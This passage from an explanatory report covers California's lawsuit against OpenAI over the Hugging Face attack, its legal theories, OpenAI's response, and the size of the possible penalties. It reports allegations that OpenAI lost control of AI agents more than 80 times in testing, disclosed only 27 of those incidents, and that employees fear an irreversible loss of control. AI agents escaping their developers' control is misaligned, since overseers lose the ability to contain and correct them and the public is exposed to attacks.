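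California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, does not rely on SB 53's definition of catastrophe either. It brings claims under the state's unfair competition law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law, which concerns interference with rights that the public shares. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards and used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. He dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He also quotes OpenAI employees who fear an irreversible loss of control, but a judge could rule for the state without deciding whether they are right.

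In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found. It also says it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. But according to the complaint, the company admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

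The fines would be small for a company of OpenAI's size. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, so even 10,000 proven violations by each would cost them $50 million in total. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter much more. These suits also come after the damage, and claims of deception are easiest to bring against a company that has made specific promises. A developer could promise less to avoid such claims, unless a law such as SB 53 required it to publish its safety plans.
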